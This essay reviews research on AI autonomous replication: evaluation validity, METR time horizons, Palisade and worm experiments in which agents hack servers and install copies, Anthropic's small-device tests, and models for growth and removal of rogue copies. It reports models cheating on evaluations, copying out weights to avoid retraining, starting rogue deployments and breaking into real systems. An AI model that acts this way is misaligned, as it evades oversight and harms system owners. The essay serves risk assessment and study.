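Uuk and colleagues called the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" in October 2026, but they did not mean that the research was especially poor. Three of them rated each study separately for three kinds of validity, and the majority decided each rating.

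Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Its results should agree with those of other tests of the same thing and be distinguishable from those of tests of something else. Content validity is whether the test covers all the important parts of what it is supposed to measure. External validity is whether the findings would hold outside the experiment. They may not if the conditions are unrealistic or the testers have not gotten the best performance out of the models.

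The review marked each study as reasonable, caution or insufficient on each of three criteria. Mostly reasonable marks made a study strong evidence and mostly caution marks made it weak evidence, but any insufficient mark made it speculative. Pan and colleagues' study and RepliBench received the same marks, reasonable for construct validity and caution for the other two criteria. Because their findings pointed in opposite directions, they cancelled out under the review's rules.

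But the two studies defined replication differently, so their results shouldn't cancel out, and both findings can be right. Together they support a more specific conclusion than "speculative": by early 2025, agents had achieved autonomous replication in the laboratory, but nobody had shown that they could sustain it outside.

Construct validity also depends on the reason for testing. If a replication test's results were hard to distinguish from those of a general programming test, it would be a bad test of replication in particular. That is a defect if replication is treated as a harm in itself, because people trying to stop runaway copies need to know about copying specifically. It matters much less if the test is used as a proxy for general competence, since measuring general ability is then close to its purpose.

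None of the 19 studies in the review was rated "reasonable" for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues argued that researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. For self-sustaining replication, the most realistic test would be to release an agent and see whether anyone could remove it.

### Whether replication scores rise with general ability

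Pan and colleagues compared each model's success rate at replication with its score on LiveBench, a public benchmark covering reasoning, coding, mathematics, language, data analysis and instruction following. The correlation was 0.694, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among individual subjects, language (0.709) and coding (0.695) had the strongest correlations with replication. No model with an average score below about 39 replicated.

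If the correlation between replication and LiveBench scores were close to 1, replication would indicate general competence, but the test would add almost nothing because LiveBench would give the same information and costs less to run. Replication would fail as a proxy if the correlation were close to 0, since passing or failing would not help predict a model's other abilities.

LiveBench scores and replication success have a correlation of 0.694, so differences in LiveBench scores account for about half of the variation in replication success (0.694 squared is 0.48). Some of the rest is probably noise, because each success rate comes from only ten attempts. With 32 models, a standard calculation puts the correlation between roughly 0.46 and 0.84. Even that range is too narrow, because 21 of the models never succeeded and many came from the same few families.

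The correlation also depends on the choice of models, which ranged from about 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. A range this wide tends to produce a high correlation. Height and basketball skill would correlate strongly in a group of toddlers and adults, but much less among professional players. Regulators will mostly want to compare fairly capable models, and among those the correlation could be considerably weaker.

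Trends over time are limited evidence that replication tests track general competence. In AISI's tests, success at replication tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025, and success at software tasks lasting at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. We would expect this if replication were a good proxy for general competence, but nearly every measure of AI ability improved over those years, so the two skills could have improved together even if neither is a good guide to the other in a particular model.

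The inference from 2023 also needs more than a correlation, because failing is reassuring only if dangerous models pass nearly every time. Pan and colleagues' threshold suggests that a model that passes has at least modest general ability. But the threshold, a score of 39, was not high, and they found that models may have been able to replicate as early as June 2024. Passing the kind of test they ran therefore shows only that a model is better than the weak ones, and a ban on every model that passes would include many whose other abilities raise no concern.

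### Judging replication by time horizon

While some researchers were building replication tests, METR moved towards measuring general ability directly. Its main measure is now a newer version of the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains in detail. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

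chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The time horizon measures difficulty, and a model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours because agents are usually several times faster than people. The model also cannot do half of all the work that people finish in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check most of the answers, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people.

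METR used this measure to assess replication when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It was concerned with what it called rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to operate independently and keep people from shutting them down. The tests that METR ran were of general software skill, and the argument went as follows:

1. The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of uncertainty from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours.
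2. If progress continued at the usual pace, even a high estimate for OpenAI's models in April 2026 was about 13 and a half hours. Other reasonable methods mostly gave less than 20 hours.
3. Such models would still fail more than half the time at software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as setting up a language model so that it keeps running when hardware fails.
4. Agents do worse in the real world than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine.
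5. Surviving while police and fraud investigators look for you requires much more reliability than this, so rogue replication was very unlikely within six months.

This reversed the inference from 2023, when ARC Evals had hoped to show that a model was not dangerous in general because it could not replicate. METR now argued that models could not sustain replication because they were not capable enough in general. This argument fits the direct-harm reading, since it treats replication as the danger to rule out. If testers can measure general competence well enough to support the argument, they have little need for replication as a proxy.

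Reliability was an important part of METR's argument. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of well under a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so this estimate is rough. Still, a copy that must keep its accounts open and its servers running for months cannot make many mistakes.

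The argument applies only to self-sustaining replication. A short time horizon is a reason to doubt that a model's copies would last, but the model may still be able to make them. Some of the models that copied themselves in Pan and colleagues' experiments were much weaker than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and mid-sized models also copied themselves in the worm experiments of 2026.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added much longer tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026)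 reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, twice the 20 hours that METR treated in 2025 as still too little for rogue replication. The 2025 argument therefore no longer rules out that current models can sustain replication. This doesn't show that they can, because METR never said that 40 hours would be enough.

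Longer time horizons are also harder to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

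Cheating also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. A measure of general skill should exclude them, but the same tricks would help an agent trying to survive on other people's machines.

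METR has also begun to examine the danger Greenblatt raised, which comes from agents inside the company that built them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable models inside four AI companies. The study concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

### Earning money and using judgement

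In the proxy reading, general competence includes earning money and paying for compute. Replication tests provide surprisingly little evidence about either. Pan and colleagues gave their agents a machine, and Zhang and colleagues' agents were already running on one. Raizada and colleagues left money out of SOCK because it was too complicated to simulate, though they thought it essential for the more advanced kinds of persistence. RepliBench does include money, but persuading a simulated person to hand some over is very different from earning a living.

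METR's time horizons do not measure how well a model can satisfy a client, as freelance work requires, or deceive someone who may become suspicious, as fraud requires, because METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

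Results from ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is relevant to whether an agent could earn enough to support itself, but does not settle the question. Plenty of paid work is less demanding than Epoch's, and an agent that works quickly and cheaply might cover its costs even on low pay.

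An agent may not need to earn money if people give it access to theirs. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly available tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions rather than only read or analyse data. If an agent's owner has already connected it to an account, the agent does not have to pass an identity check, one of the hardest obstacles in RepliBench.

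## Where copying and general competence come apart

An agent that can run on other people's computers needs no money. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested agents that spread this way, onto machines that the agents had hacked or that were open to anyone. The agents did not have to find clients, pass identity checks or rent servers. They therefore did not need two of the four abilities that make up ARA, earning an income and turning it into compute, which are the two that most resemble general competence.

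In the same year, some of the most capable models broke into outside computer systems without copying themselves anywhere. Very able models can therefore do harm without replicating, and since models of modest ability can replicate, replication is a questionable proxy for general competence.

### A small model that hacks a server and copies itself

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published a set of experiments in May. An agent started on one machine and had to break into a web server on another, find login details there, and use them to install a complete working model with its own harness. A run succeeded if the new model answered requests.

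The open-weight models in the experiment copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models could not because they run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights. According to the news site The Decoder, the researchers had Claude and GPT install an open-weight Qwen model instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 29 of 36 runs, or 81%. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single data-centre graphics card, copied its own weights and harness in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. Both figures exclude runs in which the model refused. With so few runs, the true rates could be from about 65% to 90% for Claude and from about 22% to 47% for Qwen.

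The lower figure matters more for judging replication because Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy of itself on a machine it had hacked, which is autonomous replication in the full sense. Claude installed a weaker model, and Claude itself would have kept running at Anthropic whatever happened to that model.

Some of the results support the proxy reading. Within each company's range, newer and generally better models tended to succeed more often. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs.

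Replication results track general ability much less closely when the models come from different companies. GPT-5.1 was among the most capable models in the world when it came out, but it failed in all 85 of the runs it did not refuse. METR measured the time horizon of a close relative, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours and 42 minutes. A tester who used replication to estimate general ability would have ranked GPT-5.1 well below a Qwen model that almost anyone can run.

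The comparison between GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B is not entirely fair. GPT-5.1 had to move and install a 122-billion-parameter model, a file of about 119 gigabytes, in one long session. Qwen3.6-27B had a much smaller file to move, and after breaking in it handed the rest of the job to a fresh agent, so neither agent ran out of context. These differences are also a reason to distrust the proxy, because if file size and the division of labour between agents can affect the score this much, the score partly measures things other than competence.

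The individual stages of the runs show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4 was better than Qwen3.6-27B at breaking into the server but worse at everything afterwards. It gained full control in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights across in only eight and finished with a working model in two. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 of its 48 runs, and 16 of those ended with a working copy.

Refusals complicate the ranking further. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, so its success rate falls from 33% to 15% if refusals count as failures. Qwen3.6-27B refused less often, and its rate falls only to 27%. The two models therefore tie if the tester is measuring only capability, but Qwen, the smaller model, wins comfortably if compliance also counts.

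Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States and copied itself there, and its successors did the same to servers in Finland and India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and each server had a different weakness. The result shows that such a chain is possible, but at a success rate of one in three per step, all three steps would succeed only about once in 27 attempts.

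The targets were easy. The researchers gave each one a single simple weakness and no defences, left login details where the agent could reach them, and told the agent the server's address. Real web applications rarely store login details where they are so easy to reach. Every target also had a graphics card powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory was probably finding servers that were powerful, reachable and poorly protected, but they did not test whether the agent could do this.

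### A worm that uses its victims' hardware

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran many copies of an agent in one network. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the few weaknesses it exploits. The researchers' worm uses a language model to devise an attack for each machine it encounters, and to try something else if that attack fails.

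They released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines meant to resemble a company's. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. (Guan and colleagues also say that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of detected weaknesses that the worm managed to exploit.)

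The worm gets its compute from its victims. When it captures a machine with a powerful graphics card, it installs its language model there. Copies on weaker machines, such as small connected devices, send prompts to the models on those captured machines and act on the output. Each new infection therefore costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can cut off the service.

Guan and colleagues tested this design in two parts. They had only 30 graphics cards for all their experiments, so the copies in the week-long runs used a shared pool that the researchers provided. In a separate test, the worm had to install its language model on a captured machine with a real graphics card, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Both parts worked, but the researchers did not do a week-long run on captured hardware alone, and they acknowledged that the worm might spread more slowly if it relied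 only on that hardware.

The language model was an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics card. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that such models retry attacks that have already failed, lose track of which machine they are connected to, forget passwords they found earlier and write code with basic errors. These faults would be serious in any long, varied job, and they are roughly what a tester of general competence would look for.

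The researchers' harness made up for many of these shortcomings. It divided the work into eight phases and checked that the agent had finished each one before letting it begin the next. It stored what the agent had learned, forced it to drop failing approaches, and supplied published information about the relevant security weakness. It also included tools that package the worm, install the software it needs and start the new copy. The model had repeatedly failed at this stage when it had to write the commands itself. With the tools, it started a working copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

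So people had already solved much of the copying problem before the worm was released, and the model had to handle only what they could not foresee. The danger is still real, because a criminal could write a similar harness once and use it indefinitely. But a pass on such a test depends on both the model and the harness, so it is weak evidence that the model could do a different kind of work for which nobody had prepared it.

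The model still adapted to some extent, though within one narrow field. Guan and colleagues included three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended. Given published descriptions of these weaknesses, the model gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure or to get around a security control.

Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. A population of copies can tolerate this failure rate because another copy can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). They were not fully independent, and more than a third of the machines still had no working copy after a week. Even so, repetition let the worm get much further than its model could have in a single attempt. Reliability matters more for earning money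 than for this kind of copying, because clients will not usually give an unreliable freelancer dozens of chances.

As in the Palisade experiment, the conditions favoured the attacker. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or any other active defence. The researchers deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, and a monitoring system could recognise its traffic. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, far longer than older worms that replay a fixed attack.

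Guan and colleagues call the worm "self-sustaining" because it captures its own compute. But nobody was removing copies from the network, so the experiment did not test whether the worm is self-sustaining in the stricter sense of persisting despite removal.

### Spreading to cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes the experiments behind Anthropic's October warning about small devices. The experiments tested separate parts of the problem, and much of the later argument was about whether those parts together amount to replication.

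One part of the research tested whether cheap hardware could run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) explains that no single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a small piece. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to set up its next copy would take about three days.

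The researchers had divided and installed the model themselves, so the boxes showed only that such hardware can run it. A separate test examined whether a small model can do the installing. In that test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), it installed a different model of about its own size, and the machines ranged from hobbyist boards to ordinary personal computers.

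Small models also got better at the installation task when each generation left notes for the next. Nolan reports that their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A population of models can therefore improve at this one job even if each model learns little by itself. This would raise a replication score without making the model any more capable at other work.

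In the experiment that drew the most attention, the researchers tested whether a worm could spread through a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They put the worm on one machine and told it to reach the rest. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models completed individual steps but could not combine them.

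Critics responded within a day or so. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, argued that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to support its headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

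Kurtzer was right that GLM-5.2 did not replicate. The imitation devices were too small for it, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a model with 8 billion parameters instead. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. The machines also had an open port, so no hacking was needed, and Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

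Anthropic's warning therefore depends on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman gave a rough estimate that if small models kept improving at their past rate, one with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. A small model with that ability could run on the devices it infects and direct the next infection from there. This would resolve the objection about the separate server, but not the one about the missing passwords.

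A model that fits on a household device may be very weak. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the inexpensive computer that controls some of the lights at home, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It tried to turn on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is one person's trial of a much smaller model than any Anthropic was warning about, but it illustrates how making a model small enough to fit on more devices also makes it less capable.

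Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. That familiarity is part of the problem with treating replication as a proxy for general competence, because a worm that needs only a little help from a model is still fairly close to the worms that spread before language models existed.

### What survives the objections

The experiments differ in what the agent installed and in where the model making the decisions was running:

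| Experiment | Model making the decisions, and where it ran | What it installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, Claude | Claude Opus 4.6, on Anthropic's servers | A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters | 29 of 36 runs |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen | Qwen3.6-27B, on the machine it attacked from | Its own weights and harness | 16 of 48 runs |
| Guan and colleagues, network runs | A single-card open-weight model, on a shared pool of graphics cards | The worm's agent program | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
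| Guan and colleagues, separate hardware test | The same model | The agent program and the language model | 22 of 32 attempts |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | A model with 8 billion parameters | All 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

In all three studies, people told the agents to spread, so the studies tested ability and not inclination. Evidence about inclination is mixed. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after the researchers trained it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

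The fact that the agents were told to replicate is not reassuring if the danger comes from people, because a criminal who wants a worm will give the same instruction. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate hacking methods they already know.

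Planted weaknesses and missing defences are more serious objections. They mean that none of these success rates would carry over to a typical company network, where most machines may have no weakness that a small model could find. But they concern the difficulty of breaking in. After that, Qwen3.6-27B still had to move a large file, install software on an unfamiliar machine and start a working model, and it did all of this itself. How much real networks' defences would slow such an agent depends on how many poorly protected machines with suitable hardware it can reach.

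Only Anthropic's experiment had targets without passwords, so Kurtzer's complaint about such targets does not apply to the other two studies, in which the agents had to break in.

Whether copies last depends partly on how easily they are detected. Moving 119 gigabytes across a network is conspicuous, and so is a graphics card that suddenly runs all night. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move large models, and that the agents they tested varied the transfer method between runs. They also cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intrusion, whereas each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. The 10-day figure comes from intrusions by people, many of whom were trying to hide, so a careless worm might be noticed sooner.

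The remaining finding is narrower than most of the headlines, but it still weakens replication as a proxy for general competence. A model that fits on one graphics card can break into a poorly protected machine with suitable hardware, install itself and start a copy that does the same. It needs neither money nor a cloud account. It does not have to be reliable, because little is lost when an attempt fails, and a harness can supply much of the skill it lacks.

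A model that can hack a server is hardly harmless, and a pass on the Palisade test is direct evidence of at least some hacking ability. But that evidence comes from the break-in, and the copying adds little to it. General competence was also supposed to include much more than hacking. Neither Palisade nor Guan and colleagues tested whether the same models could keep a client happy, run a business or finish a project lasting weeks, so the models' limited competence is an inference from their size and the mistakes they made. Given those mistakes, it would be surprising if they could do these tasks.

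### Intrusions without copies

The most serious incidents of 2026 involved far more capable models but no copying. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

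Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. In August it found the fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

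The false description of the test matters for judging Claude's intent, since a model that believes it is attacking a simulation has not chosen to attack a real company. It does not change what Claude was able to do, because the outside systems were real and the models got into them.

AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by another model, Claude Mythos 5, during AISI's hacking tests, and Anthropic planned a separate assessment of it. OpenAI's agents also got into outside systems during assigned work. Nolan's article cites a September report of rogue agents hacking websites and a cryptocurrency exchange.

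None of these intrusions required replication. A model running on its developer's servers can send commands to a remote machine, read the results and send more, just as a human hacker would. Copying itself to the victim's machine would help only if it was likely to be removed from the original server or needed more compute.

Copying would also be very difficult for the largest models. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. If each parameter took as much space as in the Qwen model that Claude installed, the weights would fill nearly 5 terabytes, and just holding them would require about 60 graphics cards of the kind that ran Qwen3.6-27B. Hardly any hacked machine could run such a model. Larger models are generally more competent but always harder to copy, so there is a physical reason why general competence and the ability to replicate may not increase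 together.

A model that can break into real systems may also pass a replication test if someone gives it a suitable model to install, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Palisade's experiment. The intrusions therefore do not refute the 2023 idea that a model too weak to replicate is also too weak to be dangerous. They do cast doubt on using replication as a warning, because a warning should arrive before the other dangers. The fourth Anthropic incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, completed Palisade's test in only 16% of runs, and Opus 4.6 produced the first strong result in that series. On this evidence, the ability to install a model on a hacked server became reliable at about the same time as the ability to break into real companies, which leaves little or no time to act on the warning.

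AI models may even become able to hack servers before they can copy themselves, the reverse of the order Ngo expected. Claude Opus 4 took over Palisade's server every time but almost never managed to install a working model on it. Palisade's server was too easy a target to settle the matter, since Ngo was thinking of attacks at or above expert level, but the result is a reason not to assume that copying comes first.

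### What a pass is worth now

The earlier example of 1,000 models, 20% of them dangerous, shows the effect on the proxy most clearly. With careful testing, 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones passed, so a model that passed had a 44% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose that small models and good harnesses become so common that 90% of the harmless models can pass. The number of dangerous models that pass is still 190, but the number of harmless ones rises from 240 to 720. A model that passes then has a 21% chance of being dangerous (190 of 910), up from 20% before the test.

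A failure is still somewhat informative. Of the 90 models that fail, 10 are dangerous, so a model that fails has an 11% chance of being dangerous. That is about half the starting figure, whereas a failure reduced the chance to less than a tenth of the starting figure when the harmless models found the test hard. Only one model in eleven fails, so a developer would seldom get even this modest reassurance.

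The 90% is invented, but it is plausible if the test is lenient. Under RepliBench's ten-attempt rule, a model that succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did, would succeed at least once 98% of the time if the attempts were independent. Claude Opus 4, which succeeded in two of 36 runs, would do so about 44% of the time. A regulator who adopted that rule would nearly always flag the small Qwen model but would miss Opus 4 more than half the time.

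A strict definition of replication could make the results misleading in the opposite direction. If a model must copy its own weights, Claude Opus 4.6 scores zero in Palisade's experiment because it has no access to them. Suppose a quarter of the dangerous models fail for this reason, the rest pass at the old rate of 95%, and 90% of the harmless models pass as before. A model that passes then has a 17% chance of being dangerous, compared with 42% for one that fails, so passing becomes mildly reassuring. Palisade avoided this problem by giving closed models another model's weights to install, and anyone comparing open and closed models would have to do something similar.

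One can calculate how hard a replication test must be to serve as an alarm. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by the pass rate of dangerous models divided by the pass rate of harmless ones. In the original example, 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones pass, so the ratio is about 3.2. If 90% of harmless models pass, it falls to about 1.06. If the probability of danger is 20% before the test, a pass makes danger more likely than not only if no more than about 24% of harmless models pass.

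Testers could try to make a replication test a better measure of general competence by defending the target machines, removing the ready-made tools or making the agent pay for its own compute. Each change would make the test depend more on skill at hacking, engineering or earning money, and less on copying. Palisade scored the break-in separately from the copying, so a tester who mainly wants to measure hacking skill could leave replication out.

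## How a growing population of copies could cause harm

Replication can be a poor measure of general competence and still be dangerous. On the direct-harm reading, the danger is the population of copies itself, and the argument for it is a chain of five claims:

1. A first copy runs on hardware that nobody responsible for the model controls.
2. It obtains compute for more copies.
3. New copies appear faster than people remove old ones.
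4. The copies adapt when people change their defences.
5. The population does serious damage.

Adaptation matters mainly for harm that builds up over months or years, since a fast-spreading worm can do its damage before anyone has a defence ready. Every version of the argument depends on the other four claims.

### Getting out and finding hardware

An open-weight model needs no skill to escape its developer's control, because anyone can download the weights, start an agent and tell it to spread. That person may control the copies at first but could lose control later.

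The developer of a closed model can still stop the process at this point by keeping the weights secure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an OpenAI incident in which models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. A developer can still switch off an agent that gets online, unless the agent has also taken its weights. METR's early-2026 study of agents inside AI companies found that any small rogue deployment the agents started would struggle to survive an investigation, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

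An escaped agent then needs somewhere to run its copies. Segerie's 2024 post reduced the rental case to whether the agent can steadily earn more than $1 an hour, if that is what a suitable graphics card costs. If it can, the surplus pays for a second copy, which earns its own surplus, and the number of copies grows exponentially.

One commenter on the post objected that companies will run similar agents legally and rent more servers for them as long as that is profitable. Competition should then push the price of AI work down to roughly the cost of the compute, leaving an escaped agent nothing to spend on copies. This argument is good for honest work, but it is weaker for fraud, where income doesn't depend on the going rate, and it fails for stolen hardware, which costs the agent nothing.

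Richard Ngo thought it would be hard to stop agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute. Hjalmar Wijk disagreed, arguing that an agent could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, order more through intermediaries or set up fake start-ups, and then install the cards in rented data-centre space or an ordinary office. Another commenter had rented three servers with eight high-end cards each a week earlier, without an identity check. The models in RepliBench later failed the checks they faced, but an agent would need to find only one supplier without them.

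An agent that hacks into machines doesn't need money for them, but it must find ones that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run it. It may not have to send its weights across the victim's network because, as Zhou and Freeman note, it could download them again from a public site. That site would then be one of the few places where somebody could block many new copies at once.

### Creation against removal

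Whether the copies spread depends on two rates. Let b be the rate at which the average copy creates new ones, and d the rate at which people remove copies, both per day. While suitable machines are plentiful, the number of copies after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t).

If b is larger than d, the population grows exponentially. If d is larger, it dies out.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to double within days. With a doubling time of four days and no copies removed, one copy becomes 1,024 after 40 days and about a million after 80. The creation rate b is then ln 2 / 4, or about 17% a day. Reaching this rate need not take much skill. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a complete attack by Guan and colleagues' worm at about 37%. An agent with that success rate would reach b = 17% by attacking one new machine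 about every two days.

If people remove copies at a rate of 20% a day, the difference b − d is about −2.7% a day, and the population halves every 26 days. At a removal rate of 15% a day, it would double every 30 days. A modest change in removal effort therefore determines whether the population dies out or grows until machines run out. Even at the 20% rate, it would take about 17 months to get from a million copies down to one.

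With b at 17%, the population shrinks only if the average copy lasts less than about 5.8 days. Air and colleagues cited a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If half the copies were still running after 10 days, the population would still grow, but more slowly, doubling every 6.7 days and reaching a million in 133 days instead of 80.

Chance matters a great deal at the beginning. In the standard model with random births and deaths, a single copy's line can die out even when b is larger than d, and the probability that it does is d/b. In the 10-day example that probability is 40%. If ten copies were released separately, all ten lines would die out only about once in 10,000 times. Early removal is therefore worth much more than late removal, but a person who deliberately releases many copies can remove most of the effect of chance.

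Growth slows as suitable machines run out. If K is the number of machines the agent could use, and owners clean infected machines without fixing the weakness, the population levels off at

K × (1 − d/b),

which is 60% of K in the 10-day example. If owners do fix the weakness, K itself shrinks, and the population may collapse.

Forecasts that ignore the carrying capacity, K, can produce very large numbers. Palisade built a public simulator that uses its measured success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus generated 13,000 copies in 12 simulated hours, a result Palisade calls an upper limit. The population doubled about every 53 minutes, and at that rate it would reach a million copies in under 18 hours.

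### Infected machines are not workers

Counting infected machines can lead to a large overestimate of what the population can do. In Anthropic's experiment with television boxes, one instance of a 26-billion-parameter model needed 15 devices and produced 0.39 tokens a second. A million such devices would therefore run about 67,000 instances and produce about 26,000 tokens a second in total.

A rough calculation in the comments on Segerie's post assumes a model with about 10 trillion parameters, split across 20 servers with eight high-end graphics cards each, and estimates an output of around 15,000 tokens a second. Those 160 cards might therefore produce more than half as many tokens as a million television boxes, from a model nearly 400 times as large. The commenter warned that the figures might contain mistakes, but only a very large error would change the comparison.

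The boxes' slowness also limits what kinds of work they could do. An instance this slow cannot hold a conversation with a fraud victim or react while an administrator is locking it out. It could still scan for vulnerable devices and install itself on them, since that work doesn't require quick responses.

### How fast people could remove the copies

In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted critical infrastructure across 150 countries by exploiting a single weakness, according to CleverHans, the research group behind Guan and colleagues' worm. Fixing one weakness can stop a worm like that, but it can't stop one that adapts its attack to each machine.

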